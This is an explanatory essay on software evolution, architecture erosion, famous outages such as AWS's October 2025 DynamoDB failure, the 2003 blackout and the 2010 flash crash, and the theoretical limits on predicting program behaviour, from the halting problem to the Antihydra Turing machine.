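# Can Software Outgrow Its Design and Rewrite Itself Beyond Its Engineers' Understanding?

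## What does it mean for software to outgrow its design?

Programs that people use for years rarely keep their original design. Programmers add functions, fix faults and adapt the program to new machines, and eventually the engineers in charge may be unable to explain everything it does. Some of them then say that the system has outgrown its design, or that it has a mind of its own. Software engineers have measured the growth of large programs since the late 1960s. For most of that time only people changed the programs, but some AI systems now edit code too, including parts of their own.

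### The parts of a software system

A program's source code is the text that people (or AI systems) write and read. A compiler, itself a program, translates that text into machine code, the instructions that a particular processor can execute. The translation usually discards the names, the comments and some of the structure that made the text readable, so engineers who lose the source code cannot simply recover it from the compiled program.

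A running program also has a state, which is everything in the machine's memory at that moment, such as who has logged in and what is in each basket. Configuration (such as the tax rate or the address of the payment service) and stored data (such as the price list and past orders) sit outside the code and affect behaviour just as much. An employee who types a wrong price changes what the shop does without touching the source code.

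A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. An AI agent combines an AI model with software, which engineers call the scaffold, that lets the model take actions such as editing files and running programs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also defines an agent as planning and acting with little or no human oversight.

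### Three claims in one word

"Outgrow" can mean that a system exceeds its engineers' understanding, changes itself, or escapes control. Any one of these can happen without the other two.

Software is opaque to a person or team if they cannot explain its behaviour. Suppose a company still runs a payroll program from the 1980s. The programmers who wrote it have retired, and nobody on the present staff knows why it rounds one allowance down. The program is opaque to the staff, even though its code has not changed in years and the accounts department could switch it off at any time. One of the retired programmers might still be able to explain the rounding, so the same program can be opaque to one person and not to another.

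Self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to its own code, scaffold or weights and that affects its later behaviour. A ten-line script that prints how often it has run, and keeps count by overwriting a number in its own source file, meets this definition, yet its author can predict every future version and anyone can delete the file. An online shop that remembers a customer's last order does not meet it, because the shop changes only its data.

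A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, may be short enough for an analyst to explain line by line, and all its copies may be identical. But if the copies are on thousands of machines whose owners nobody can reach, the worm is out of control, in the sense that nobody can reliably stop it, correct it or reverse what it does.

A manager's complaint that "nobody understands this system any more" doesn't show whether the system rewrites itself or whether its off switch works.

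### How human changes carry a system away from its plan

In ordinary software, people cause the drift away from a design. Engineers use "architecture" to mean the division of a system into parts and the rules about which parts may depend on which. *Understanding software architecture erosion* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 73 studies, distinguishes the intended architecture from the implemented one. It defines erosion as a lasting tendency of the implemented architecture to violate the intended one or to become resistant to change. It uses "intended architecture" to mean the one the team wants now, which may differ from the one in the original documents, so a planned redesign is not erosion, however far it moves from the first plan.

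In the online shop, the plan might allow only the payments component to read card details. Before a busy holiday, a programmer lets the refunds page read them directly because that saves two days. The shortcut works, and the next programmer who finds it assumes it is normal practice and copies it. *Architectural Degradation* (Ahmad, Su and colleagues, 2025) collected causes from 108 studies, including hasty fixes of this kind, poor documentation and the loss of knowledge within teams. *Architectural Degradation* (Ahmad, Su and colleagues, 2026), a larger review of 284 studies, concludes that the damage accumulates through routine maintenance and undocumented changes, and rarely comes from a single poor decision.

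Erosion also occurs in small systems, as Li and colleagues pointed out, and it can stay hidden for a long time because a program with a decayed structure may still perform well. Engineers have become good at finding erosion but are less good at fixing it. The 2026 review by Ahmad and colleagues counted 238 tools, most of them for detection, and found that the remedies were scattered and much less mature.

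### The growth of OS/360

The best-known measurements of a program growing as its engineers worked on it come from IBM. In *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman (1976) studied OS/360, an operating system (the software that manages a computer and runs its other programs). They studied it from the outside, with three measurements for each of 21 releases: its size in modules (the units that made up the program), the number of modules programmers had worked on for that release, and the days since the previous release.

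From one release to the next the figures jumped about. The long-run trends were strikingly smooth:

- The system grew by about 200 modules per release, from a base of about 760.
- The share of modules that programmers had to touch rose along the curve 0.14 + 0.0012*R*², where *R* is the number of the release. Belady and Lehman used this share as a measure of complexity, for want of a better one.
- The pace of work stayed at about eleven modules a day throughout, although IBM changed its methods, its tools and the size of its staff.

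Together these trends imply a steep rise in effort. At release 5 the system had some 1,760 modules and the team had to touch 17 per cent of them, about 300, which is a month's work at eleven a day. At release 20 it had 4,760 modules and the share was 62 per cent. That makes about 2,950 modules, or roughly nine months. (Releases overlapped, so the real intervals differed.)

The system also seemed to have a limit on how much it could grow in one release, and that limit hardly changed in almost a decade. Most releases added fewer than 400 modules. Three added more. IBM had to follow the first with an unplanned clean-up release, and the other two brought long delays and disappointing performance. After one of those two, the system split into at least two separate systems.

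This regularity led Belady and Lehman to compare the project to a "self-regulating organism". They attributed it to feedback. Users and managers press for new functions, and the system grows. Under the pressure of work, design and testing get worse and the documentation falls behind. Faults pile up until the team has to spend a release mostly on repairs and restructuring, during which the system barely grows or shrinks. Then the pressure for new functions builds again.

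They also modelled why the program became harder to change. In each interval the team removes some faults and, since repairs are imperfect, introduces others. That leaves two groups of faults, old and new. In the next interval each group divides in the same way, so the number of groups with different histories doubles every time. Even if the team removes exactly as many faults as it introduces, the faults become more tangled, because more and more of the remaining ones stem from repairs to earlier repairs.

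The organism in the comparison is the whole project, which includes the program, its documentation, and the people and organisation that maintain it. It regulates itself through overworked programmers and worried managers. In this account, OS/360 did not alter any of its own modules, so the study is not evidence of software that changes itself. It does show that managers had less freedom than they supposed over how fast a system could grow, but not that they were unable to stop it.

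Belady and Lehman had 21 data points from one system, though early figures from a second, smaller operating system looked similar. They acknowledged that their model represented the behaviour without explaining it, but still proposed three general laws: a system in use keeps changing until replacing it becomes cheaper, its disorder increases unless someone works to reduce it, and its growth follows smooth long-range trends even if it looks erratic close up.

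Lehman later extended the list to eight laws and restricted them to programs that model a human activity or another part of the real world. *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project* (Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues, 2013) explains that a program that only has to meet a fixed specification is finished once it is correct. A payroll program is never finished in this sense, because tax law changes.

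Later tests of Lehman's laws have had mixed results. Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*, compared the main tests on open-source software. All of them supported the law of continuing change and the later law of continuing growth, but most contradicted the law of increasing complexity. In the Linux kernel, average complexity per function fell over time, though partly because programmers kept adding small functions. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) reports that its open-source data mostly disagree with the law of smooth growth, but notes that Lehman had worked mainly on private, centrally managed projects.

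Individual cases show that software can grow without becoming more disordered. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) describes a redesign of the Mozilla web browser that made its parts less dependent on one another, and they stayed that way as the browser kept growing. Software can also stop growing while programmers still maintain it. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues found that the code of glibc, a basic library in most Linux systems, levelled off after 2005 at a little over a million lines, though its programmers continued to fix and adapt it. The robust finding is that people keep changing the software they use, but whether it decays depends on how much work they put into keeping it in order.

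### Designed or evolved?

If nobody planned the system that now exists, in what sense did anybody design it? In *Essence and Accidents of Software Engineering*, Brooks (1986), who had managed the OS/360 software project, separated the accidental difficulties of programming, such as clumsy languages and slow machines, from the essential ones, and argued that complexity is essential. Programmers merge parts of a program that are alike, so a larger program has more *different* parts, and the interactions between them multiply faster than the parts do. The program soon has too many states to list, let alone understand. Much of the complexity is also arbitrary, because the software has to fit institutions and other systems that different people designed in different ways, and redesigning the software alone cannot remove it. Successful software grows more complex still, as users try it on tasks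 at the edge of its original purpose and keep it long after the machine it first ran on has gone.

On this view, engineers may fail to understand a system even when nobody has been careless. But Brooks still saw value in design. The essay's advice to "grow, don't build, software" means starting with a skeleton program that runs but does nothing useful, then filling it in piece by piece, from the top down, according to a design. Its last recommendation is that companies find and train great designers.

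In *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Edward Lee gave the designer a smaller role than the philosopher Daniel Dennett had. Dennett had offered software as a model case of top-down intelligent design, using the example of a lift controller, for which an engineer foresees every contingency and specifies every response. Lee accepted this up to a point for simple or safety-critical programs, but not for Wikipedia, a banking system or a smartphone. Those developed through decades of revisions and failures, in which the software, the tools for writing it and its users' habits shaped one another. Lee borrowed an old remark about Breton fishing boats, that builders copy the boats that come back, so one could say that the sea designs them. Similarly, he suggested, teenagers may have done more to shape Snapchat than its engineers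 did. In this view, the engineer is part designer and part breeder, combining and altering existing programs.

Lee describes evolution across populations of programs, a bolder idea than the gradual change of one program that Lehman measured. The analogy works well for selection, because users abandon most software and programmers copy what survives. It is weaker where Lee likens a running program to a living thing. Lee says Wikipedia's software replicates "with the help of humans", but humans do most of the work of replicating it. Lee also writes that engineers have less control over their designs than they think. This applies to what software becomes over the years, and engineers can still shut down a server.

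Brooks and Lee disagree less about the facts than about what "design" means. Few large systems count as designed if somebody must have planned the whole system, but nearly all do, including OS/360, if it is enough that somebody made each change for a reason. More measurements of growth would not settle which meaning to use.

*The Case for Software Evolution* (Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) argues that software has already passed the limits of human comprehension, and that programmers imitate evolution by hand when they copy code (inheritance), make small edits (mutation) and join modules from different programs (recombination). It argues that it is time to "get the human out of the loop", and presents a repair tool as a first step. Given a program, a test that it fails and a set of tests that it passes, the tool deletes statements near the fault, or inserts statements from elsewhere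 in the same program, until some variant passes every test. It had fixed faults in programs totalling over two million lines, in under five minutes on average. The tool edits other programs, not itself, and the tests define what counts as a repair.

Le Goues and colleagues offer weaker support for the claim about comprehension. They cite a Mozilla developer who complained in 2005 of almost 300 new bugs a day, and estimates that maintenance can take up to 90 per cent of a project's cost. Those figures show that faults arrived faster than people could deal with them, but a programmer given a week might still have been able to explain any one of them.

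## Why do large systems seem to have minds of their own?

Decades of drift can leave engineers knowing little about a system they run, but people call it stubborn, moody or spiteful because of how it behaves over short periods. It may answer the same request differently on two days, break again after a repair, or fail only when nobody is watching. Ordinary mechanisms produce all of these effects.

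### How faults imitate intention

Large systems do many things at once. Suppose an online shop has one lamp left and two customers press "buy" at the same moment. For each customer, a separate process reads the stock count, takes the payment if the count is one, and then sets it to zero. If the second process reads the count before the first has set it to zero, the shop sells the same lamp twice. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of simultaneous processes. The shop may sell thousands of lamps correctly before the fault appears, and a programmer who tests the code with one customer at a time will never see it.

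Looking for such a fault can make it disappear. To find out what a program is doing, programmers usually either add instructions that record each step or pause the program partway through. Both change the timing, so the unlucky overlap may no longer happen. Programmers call a fault like this a heisenbug, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg.

People also underestimate how often unlucky timing happens. *The Coming Software Apocalypse* (Somers, 2017) quotes Chris Newcombe, an engineer who had worked on Amazon's cloud services, warning that human intuition is poor at judging "extremely rare" combinations of events in systems that handle millions of requests per second. At a million requests per second, a combination with a one-in-a-billion chance per request occurs about every 17 minutes.

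Some faults depend on a part of the system's state that nobody is monitoring. One night in April 2014, people in Washington State who dialled 911 got a busy signal for six hours. According to Somers, a server in Colorado counted the calls it routed and used the count to give each call an identifier. The programmers had capped the count somewhere in the millions. Shortly before midnight the count passed that limit, and the server began to reject new calls, although the code and the calls were the same as the day before. The programmers had not foreseen the problem and had set no alarm for it, so engineers took until morning to trace the fault. They could fix it by changing one number.

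Feedback makes small faults grow. A program whose request fails will usually try again, which is sensible if the failure was a one-off. But if the server failed because it was overloaded, the retries add to its load, more requests fail, and the programs retry those too. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016), a study of outages at large internet services, describes several of these "recovery storms". At Facebook in 2010, an automatic procedure for handling configuration errors caused client programs to flood a group of databases with queries. The overloaded databases stopped responding properly, so the clients kept retrying.

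Automated systems also act on one another. In a 2015 Google incident listed by Gunawi and colleagues, heavy traffic triggered an automatic defence against hostile requests. The defence sent some of the traffic to a CAPTCHA, a test for telling people from programs. This made client programs retry, which increased the traffic further. From outside, the service would have seemed to be working against its own users.

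Sometimes a pattern of failures is a coincidence. On one day in the summer of 2015, United Airlines grounded its fleet, the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading, the front page of the Wall Street Journal's website crashed and Seattle's 911 service failed. Somers recalls that the coincidence looked like a coordinated attack.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, one of its databases, DynamoDB, became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. The disruption lasted until the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a race condition between programs that keep a list of addresses up to date.

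Before a program can contact an online service, it must look up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns numerical addresses. DynamoDB's addresses lead to load balancers, machines that distribute incoming requests. DynamoDB alone has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which need updating as AWS adds load balancers and works around broken ones. AWS therefore automated the updates and split the work between two kinds of program.

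The DNS Planner monitors the health and capacity of the load balancers and periodically produces a new plan. For each name that programs use to reach DynamoDB, the plan lists which load balancers to use and how much traffic each should get. The DNS Enactors carry out the plans by changing the DNS records. Three Enactors worked independently, each in a separate group of data centres, so that a failure in one place would not stop the updates.

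An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. Then it works through the names one by one. If another Enactor is working on the same name, the first one keeps trying until it succeeds. After the last name, it runs a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it just applied.

On 19 October these rules combined badly:

1. A slow Enactor started on its plan and met unusually long delays.
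2. The Planner meanwhile went on producing newer plans.
3. A fast Enactor picked up one of the newer plans, applied it to every name and began its clean-up.
4. At the same time the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and overwrote the newer plan with its own old one. Its check at the start no longer meant anything, because so much time had passed.
5. The fast Enactor's clean-up came across this old plan, many generations out of date, and deleted it. The plan was now the one in use, so all the addresses under that name disappeared with it.

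From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, any program that looked up DynamoDB's main name in the region got an empty answer. The automation could not fix this because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state. That state prevented all three Enactors from applying any further plans, even correct ones from the Planner.

After fifty minutes, at 12:38 a.m., engineers identified the DNS records as the cause. They had restored the records by hand by 2:25. Customers were able to reconnect over the next fifteen minutes, as their machines discarded the empty DNS answers they had stored.

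By then the fault had spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. An EC2 program manages the physical servers and holds a lease on each, a temporary claim that it must keep renewing. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so during the outage the leases ran out one after another. EC2 could not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease, but those already running kept running.

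When DynamoDB came back, the management program began renewing leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before the program could finish them, and every timeout added another attempt to the queue. The program was running constantly but making no progress, a condition AWS calls "congestive collapse". AWS had no established procedure for it, and engineers tried several remedies before they began, at 4:14 a.m., to limit the incoming work and restart selected machines. This emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again.

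The new virtual machines still needed their network settings, and the program that distributes those now had its own backlog. Another system, which tests whether machines behind a load balancer are healthy, began testing new ones before their settings had arrived. Machines failed one test and passed the next, so the system kept removing them from service and putting them back. This extra work slowed the tests, which triggered another automatic safeguard that took working capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched the safeguard off and the capacity returned. EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 p.m. AWS also disabled the DNS Planner and the Enactors worldwide, planning to fix the race condition before turning them back on.

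Technical faults produced behaviour that a customer might have mistaken for malice. The system deleted the one record that nearly everybody needed because the clean-up went by age, and the record in use happened to be old. An inconsistency then blocked the Enactors, so the system seemed to reject every attempt at repair. After DynamoDB returned, a queue grew faster than a program could empty it, causing a relapse that looked like defiance. The load balancers seemed indecisive because tests ran too early.

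None of the programs changed its method, as it should have if it was acting with a purpose. A saboteur whom the engineers had blocked at one point would have tried another. Once the queues were empty and the settings had arrived, the EC2 and load-balancing software resumed normal service under the same rules that had prolonged the outage.

Many developers joked afterwards that "it's always DNS". InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a correction from the cloud specialist Yan Cui, who called the DNS failure the first symptom and the race condition the root cause. AWS's summary gives no reason for the slow Enactor's delays, but that reason isn't needed to explain the outage, because the design was unsafe whenever an Enactor fell far enough behind, for whatever reason.

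### The 2003 blackout

AWS traced its outage quickly because it had the code, the records and the engineers who knew the system. A race condition in Ohio's power grid took much longer to find.

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. It began when high-voltage lines belonging to the Ohio company FirstEnergy sagged into trees the company had failed to trim. The control room should have received alarms, but the alarm software had stopped working without alerting anyone. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) recounts how operators trusted screens that showed old information and discounted phone calls about worsening conditions on their grid.

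A computer worm called Blaster had started to spread three days earlier, and people speculated that it had caused the blackout or made it worse. GE Energy, which made the alarm software, did not rule this out at first, even though Blaster attacked Windows and the alarm system did not run on Windows. Half a dozen GE Energy employees, working with FirstEnergy and outside consultants, went through about a million lines of code.

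They found the fault after about eight weeks. Two processes could gain permission to write to the same data at the same time, which could corrupt it. The corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Unprocessed events piled up behind it until the server failed. The program then moved to a backup server, still stalled, and that server failed too. Gunawi and colleagues found the same weakness in cloud services, where one bug could disable several supposedly independent machines because they all ran the same software.

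The two processes could collide only within a window of milliseconds. GE Energy counted more than three million hours of operation at its customers' sites without a collision. Although adding delays can hide a race condition, the engineers managed to reproduce this crash in the laboratory only by inserting delays into the code and feeding it alarms, which widened the window until the processes collided.

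The official inquiry mostly blamed FirstEnergy's poor communications, inadequate training and neglected trees. The race condition explains why the alarms stopped, but not, by itself, why a fault on one company's lines spread so far.

### The flash crash of 2010

GE Energy could at least read all the code that mattered. When programs belonging to many firms interact, nobody can.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them within 15 minutes. No news explained it. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and were back near $40 a few minutes later.

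Staff of two regulators, the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, in September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. A large investor, whom the press identified as Waddell & Reed, used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

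*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes the feedback loop. The first sales increased trading volume, which made the program sell faster. Fast automated traders added to the volume without adding buyers. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report on a "hot potato" effect, in which these traders' programs bought contracts and resold them to one another within moments. Heavy trading normally suggests plenty of willing buyers, but by 2:45 p.m. almost none were left. The exchange's own software then halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and when trading resumed, prices steadied and began to climb.

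Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade and the accounts behind it, and they found that the fast traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. The chart alone could not have shown this, because a crowd of panicking investors would have produced a similar one. The fast traders kept to their usual small holdings, and together with the slower market makers they never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. These findings fit the official account but don't independently support it, because the regulators had drawn on an early version of the same research.

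Fortune (2016) notes that this account was widely criticised and that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, contested it. In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with "spoofing", or placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders on the day of the crash. One of his programs changed its orders more than 81,000 times that day, and those orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all visible sell orders.

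Sarao's admission that he contributed to an imbalance does not settle what caused the crash. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest fall began. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the orders millisecond by millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. His orders were far from the current price, and on the days they studied, imbalances that far out had little or no relation to subsequent price changes. They considered the official explanation sufficient. But they conceded that if some firms had been using programs to look for imbalances of this kind, nobody could now rule out an effect.

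Even the recovery has rival explanations. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a major share fund began arriving late at about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began labelling those trades as delayed, and prices started to rise immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could no longer trust their information, and returned once they could see from the labels which prices were old. The delays may instead have been a side effect of frantic trading. The data did not show which explanation was right, or whether the labels or the five-second halt caused prices to recover.

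Aldrich and colleagues wrote that the argument was so hard to settle because analysts do not have the specifications of the trading programs active that afternoon, they cannot run the afternoon again, and several possible causes were at work at once. The programs are secret for commercial reasons, and the regulators could in principle have demanded to see them. But even publishing all the code would not have solved the harder problem of reconstructing how thousands of programs and people would have acted without Waddell & Reed, or without Sarao.

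### How often does anyone find the cause?

Famous failures are a poor guide here, because a failure with a good explanation makes a better story. Gunawi and colleagues collected 1,247 news stories and company reports on 597 unplanned outages from 2009 to 2015 at 32 popular internet services, including Gmail, Facebook, Netflix and Amazon's EC2. They found no cause in public reports for 355 of the outages (59 per cent).

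Gunawi and colleagues used only public sources and deliberately left out companies' internal records, so their label "unknown" means that the cause was unknown to an outside reader. A company may have found the fault within the hour and said nothing because the outage was short, the cause was embarrassing, or no one outside asked. The study therefore does not show that engineers fail to explain most outages.

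The blackout shows that a known cause can stay out of the news for months. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* reports that FirstEnergy and GE Energy had identified the bug by late October 2003. GE Energy sent its other customers a warning and a fix on 20 November, and FirstEnergy informed the official investigators. The public learned of the bug in February 2004. A survey of press reports at the end of 2003 would have had to list the cause as unknown, although more than a hundred of GE Energy's customers had received the fix.

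So if the published explanations were right, at most 59 per cent of these outages remained a mystery to the companies, and the true share could be far smaller. But the explanations vary in depth. Some reports ran to thousands of words, while others blamed "a configuration problem", which could mean that a person had typed a wrong setting or that a bug had corrupted a right one. The sample also leans towards popular services, which attract more headlines and tend to publish fuller reports.

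Among the publicly reported causes, the most common were upgrades (16 per cent), network failures (15 per cent) and bugs (15 per cent), followed by configuration errors and overload. None of these causes disappeared over the seven years.

Gunawi and colleagues also asked why services with so many backups still fail. A backup helps only if the system detects the failure, the switchover software works, and the backup itself is sound. Every safeguard adds software with its own faults, and the researchers found that each of these steps had failed in some outages.

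### A mess, but not a mind

UnHerd summed up the argument of Somers's article by saying that we are not fully in control of software, "not because it's developed a mind of its own, but because it's a mess." The summary is fair, though the contrast is UnHerd's wording. Somers writes that the software in the 911 outage followed its programmers' instructions exactly, but the instructions were wrong. Somers regards software failures as failures of understanding and imagination, unlike the failure of a rivet.

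Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Somers that engineers used to be able to test electromechanical systems exhaustively. The interlocking equipment at a railway crossing had so few possible arrangements that engineers could describe them all on a few sheets of paper and run trains against each one. Software has too many states to test this way, as Brooks argued. It is also easy to change and takes up no more room as it grows, so people keep adding to it.

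Somers's most striking example of a mess is the software in Toyota's cars. For years drivers complained that the cars accelerated by themselves, which made them seem wilful. Experts from NASA, the US space agency, studied the code for nearly ten months and found no evidence that it was to blame, but could not rule it out. Then Michael Barr, an expert witness for the victims of a fatal crash in 2007, had a team study it for 18 months. Barr called it "spaghetti code", a tangle that had built up as programmers wove new features around old ones. The team showed that the onboard computer could cause unintended acceleration in more than ten million ways, and that changing a single bit of memory, from one to zero or the reverse, could be enough. A jury found Toyota responsible, though Barr's team had shown only that the software could have caused such a crash, not that it caused this one.

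"Mess" describes the Toyota case well but the Amazon outage less well. The Planner and the Enactors had separate jobs and simple rules, and AWS could describe them in a few paragraphs. Newcombe described this sort of fault better, writing that the most dangerous bugs can be errors of design, in which the code does what its designers intended but the design fails in some "rare" situation.

Tidying the code does not remove an error in the design. Newcombe and colleagues at Amazon used TLA+, a language in which engineers outline a system's logic and state the conditions it must always meet. A computer then checks every sequence of events the outline allows and reports any that breaks a condition. The method found subtle faults in the core of S3, Amazon's main storage service. It checks only the outline, not the program people later write. But it can find a harmful order of events that no engineer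 thought of, and the October 2025 fault lay in the order of events.

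## Can every program's behaviour be explained?

Engineers traced the Amazon outage and the Ohio alarm failure to the order in which programs wrote their data. They were perhaps lucky to have the code and good records. A stronger claim is that an explanation exists for everything a program does, whether or not anyone has found it.

### Booch's argument

The software engineer Grady Booch stated this view in *On the Ontological Nature of Software-Intensive Systems* (2010), an essay for IBM that warns against naive comparisons between the brain and a computer. Booch writes that a software system "manifests no irreducible complexity", meaning that what the whole system does comes entirely from its parts and the way they connect. He extends this to neural networks and to genetic algorithms, programs that improve a set of candidate solutions by copying, altering and selecting them. The essay describes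 both as "(formally) unpredictable" but maintains that "no Deus ex machina is needed", meaning that their behaviour can be explained without bringing in anything from outside the system.

The claim follows from how processors work. Each instruction changes the machine's state in a way that the processor's designers have specified, so the new state follows from the previous state, the instruction and any input that arrived in between. This holds for every instruction in a run, and every run has, in principle, a complete record of these steps, called a trace. The same is true of neural networks, because they run as ordinary arithmetic on ordinary processors.

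This argument also applies to programs that seem to be exceptions, but their traces have to include more detail. The result of a race condition depends on timing, so the trace has to include the order in which the processes ran. If a program draws random numbers from electrical noise, the trace has to include those numbers. Radiation occasionally flips a bit of memory and makes the machine depart from its code, but an engineer could in principle record that physical cause too.

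Booch's thesis rules out a hidden extra ingredient, such as a will of the system's own. It doesn't guarantee that anyone recorded the trace or that a person could use it. No one had recorded the whole of the flash crash, for example. Even when a full trace exists, it may be too long to read. One processor core can carry out three billion instructions in a second, and a person reading one instruction per second without sleeping would need 95 years to read them all.

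In the same essay, Booch compares a naive use of the computer metaphor in neuroscience to studying the New York Stock Exchange with a few logic analysers, which record the signals in digital circuits. A researcher who did this would learn something, but little about economics.

### Explaining, predicting and understanding the purpose

Explaining a failure afterwards is usually much easier than predicting it. After the October 2025 outage, AWS's engineers had to reconstruct one sequence of events. Predicting it would have meant considering the many orders in which a Planner and three Enactors could act, with every possible delay. People can also predict behaviour they can't explain. The staff who run the old payroll program know that it will round one allowance down next month, but none of them knows why.

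A trace also leaves out purpose, which an explanation includes. A full trace of the Amazon outage would contain the instruction that deleted DynamoDB's addresses and every instruction that led up to it. It would not show that the design was safe only if an Enactor finished its work before its initial check went out of date, which is the fact the engineers most needed. To see this, an engineer has to know what the check was for. The engineer can then also work out what would have happened if the Enactor had repeated the check before each name, whereas a trace covers only the run that took place.

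Some programs may have little purpose behind their behaviour. Suppose a school uses a genetic algorithm to draw up its timetable, and it puts chemistry on Friday afternoon. The trace shows which random change moved chemistry there and that the new timetable scored better than its rivals. The school can explain the scoring rule, because somebody chose it. No one picked the time of the lesson, which may be on Friday afternoon only because an early random change put it there and no later one improved on it. Trained neural networks pose the same difficulty on a far larger scale.

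### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Mathematicians have proved that there are limits to predicting what a program will do. The best-known limit comes from the halting problem, the simple question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no universal procedure can answer it (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

The usual modern proof starts by supposing that somebody has written a perfect checker. Given the text of any program and an input, the checker always returns the correct answer, "halts" or "runs forever". A programmer can then use it to build a contrary program, which works like this:

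1. It takes the text of some program as its input.
2. It uses the checker to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input.
3. If the answer is "halts", the contrary program goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", it stops at once.

The programmer runs the contrary program on its own text. If the checker returns "halts", the program loops forever, and if the checker returns "runs forever", the program halts. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

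In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a much broader result. Rice's theorem covers every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No procedure can decide such a property correctly for all programs. (The theorem does not apply to properties of the text. Anyone can check whether a program is longer than 100 lines.)

The proof shows that a checker able to decide whether any program returns the correct total for every shopping basket could also be used to solve the halting problem. For any program P, an engineer could write a second program that runs P, discards its output, and then adds up the basket with code known to be right. The second program always returns the correct total if P halts, and never returns anything if P runs forever. The checker's result for the second program would therefore show whether P halts. The same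 construction works for other properties, with small adjustments.

These theorems establish that every method fails on some program, but not that there is a single program on which every method fails. A programmer needs no universal method to see that a loop through the months of the year stops after twelve rounds. If one method fails on a program, an engineer can try another or rewrite the program so that the answer is obvious.

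Researchers have even worked out whether each program in an entire class halts. The online project bbchallenge studies Turing machines, the simple model computers that Turing used in his proof, and looks for busy beaver numbers. A busy beaver number is the most steps a machine of a given size can run before halting, so finding it requires establishing whether each machine of that size halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* reports the result for machines with five states. The researchers listed 181,385,789 machines and determined whether each one halts. The longest finite run took 47,176,870 steps. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but the researchers needed methods only for these machines.

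Real computers also differ from Turing machines in having finite memory. A program that receives no further input must eventually either halt or return to an earlier state, after which it will repeat itself forever. In principle, one could therefore decide whether it halts by running it until it stops or repeats a state. But one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, so this could take far too long to be a reliable test.

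### Antihydra

Even a tiny program can be unpredictable. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a few states. The state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The following table is the complete program of Antihydra, a six-state machine that starts in state A on a tape of zeros.

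| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move right, stay in A |
| B | write 0, move left, go to C | write 1, move left, go to E |
| C | write 1, move left, go to D | write 1, move left, stay in C |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 0, move left, go to B |
| E | write 1, move left, go to F | write 1, move right, stay in E |
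| F | halt | write 0, move right, go to A |

Nobody knows whether the machine ever halts. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, a contributor called mxdys reported its erratic behaviour in June 2024. Another, Racheline, soon worked out that Antihydra's writing and moving amount to a calculation with two numbers, a value that starts at 8 and a count that starts at 0. If the value is even, the count goes up by 2, and if it is odd, the count goes down by 1. Then the value grows by half of itself, rounded down, and the calculation repeats. The machine halts if the count ever reaches −1.

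The value runs through 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90. Most of these are even, so the count has reached 11 by then. The machine would halt only if, at some point, more than two-thirds of all the values so far had been odd.

That looks extremely unlikely. Volunteers have run the calculation for 2^38 rounds, about 275 billion, and by then the count had passed 137 billion. If odd and even values came up at random, as in coin flips, the chance of the count ever falling back to −1 would begin with more than 28 billion zeros after the decimal point. But each value is determined by the one before, not by chance, and no one has proved that an enormous surplus of odd values never occurs.

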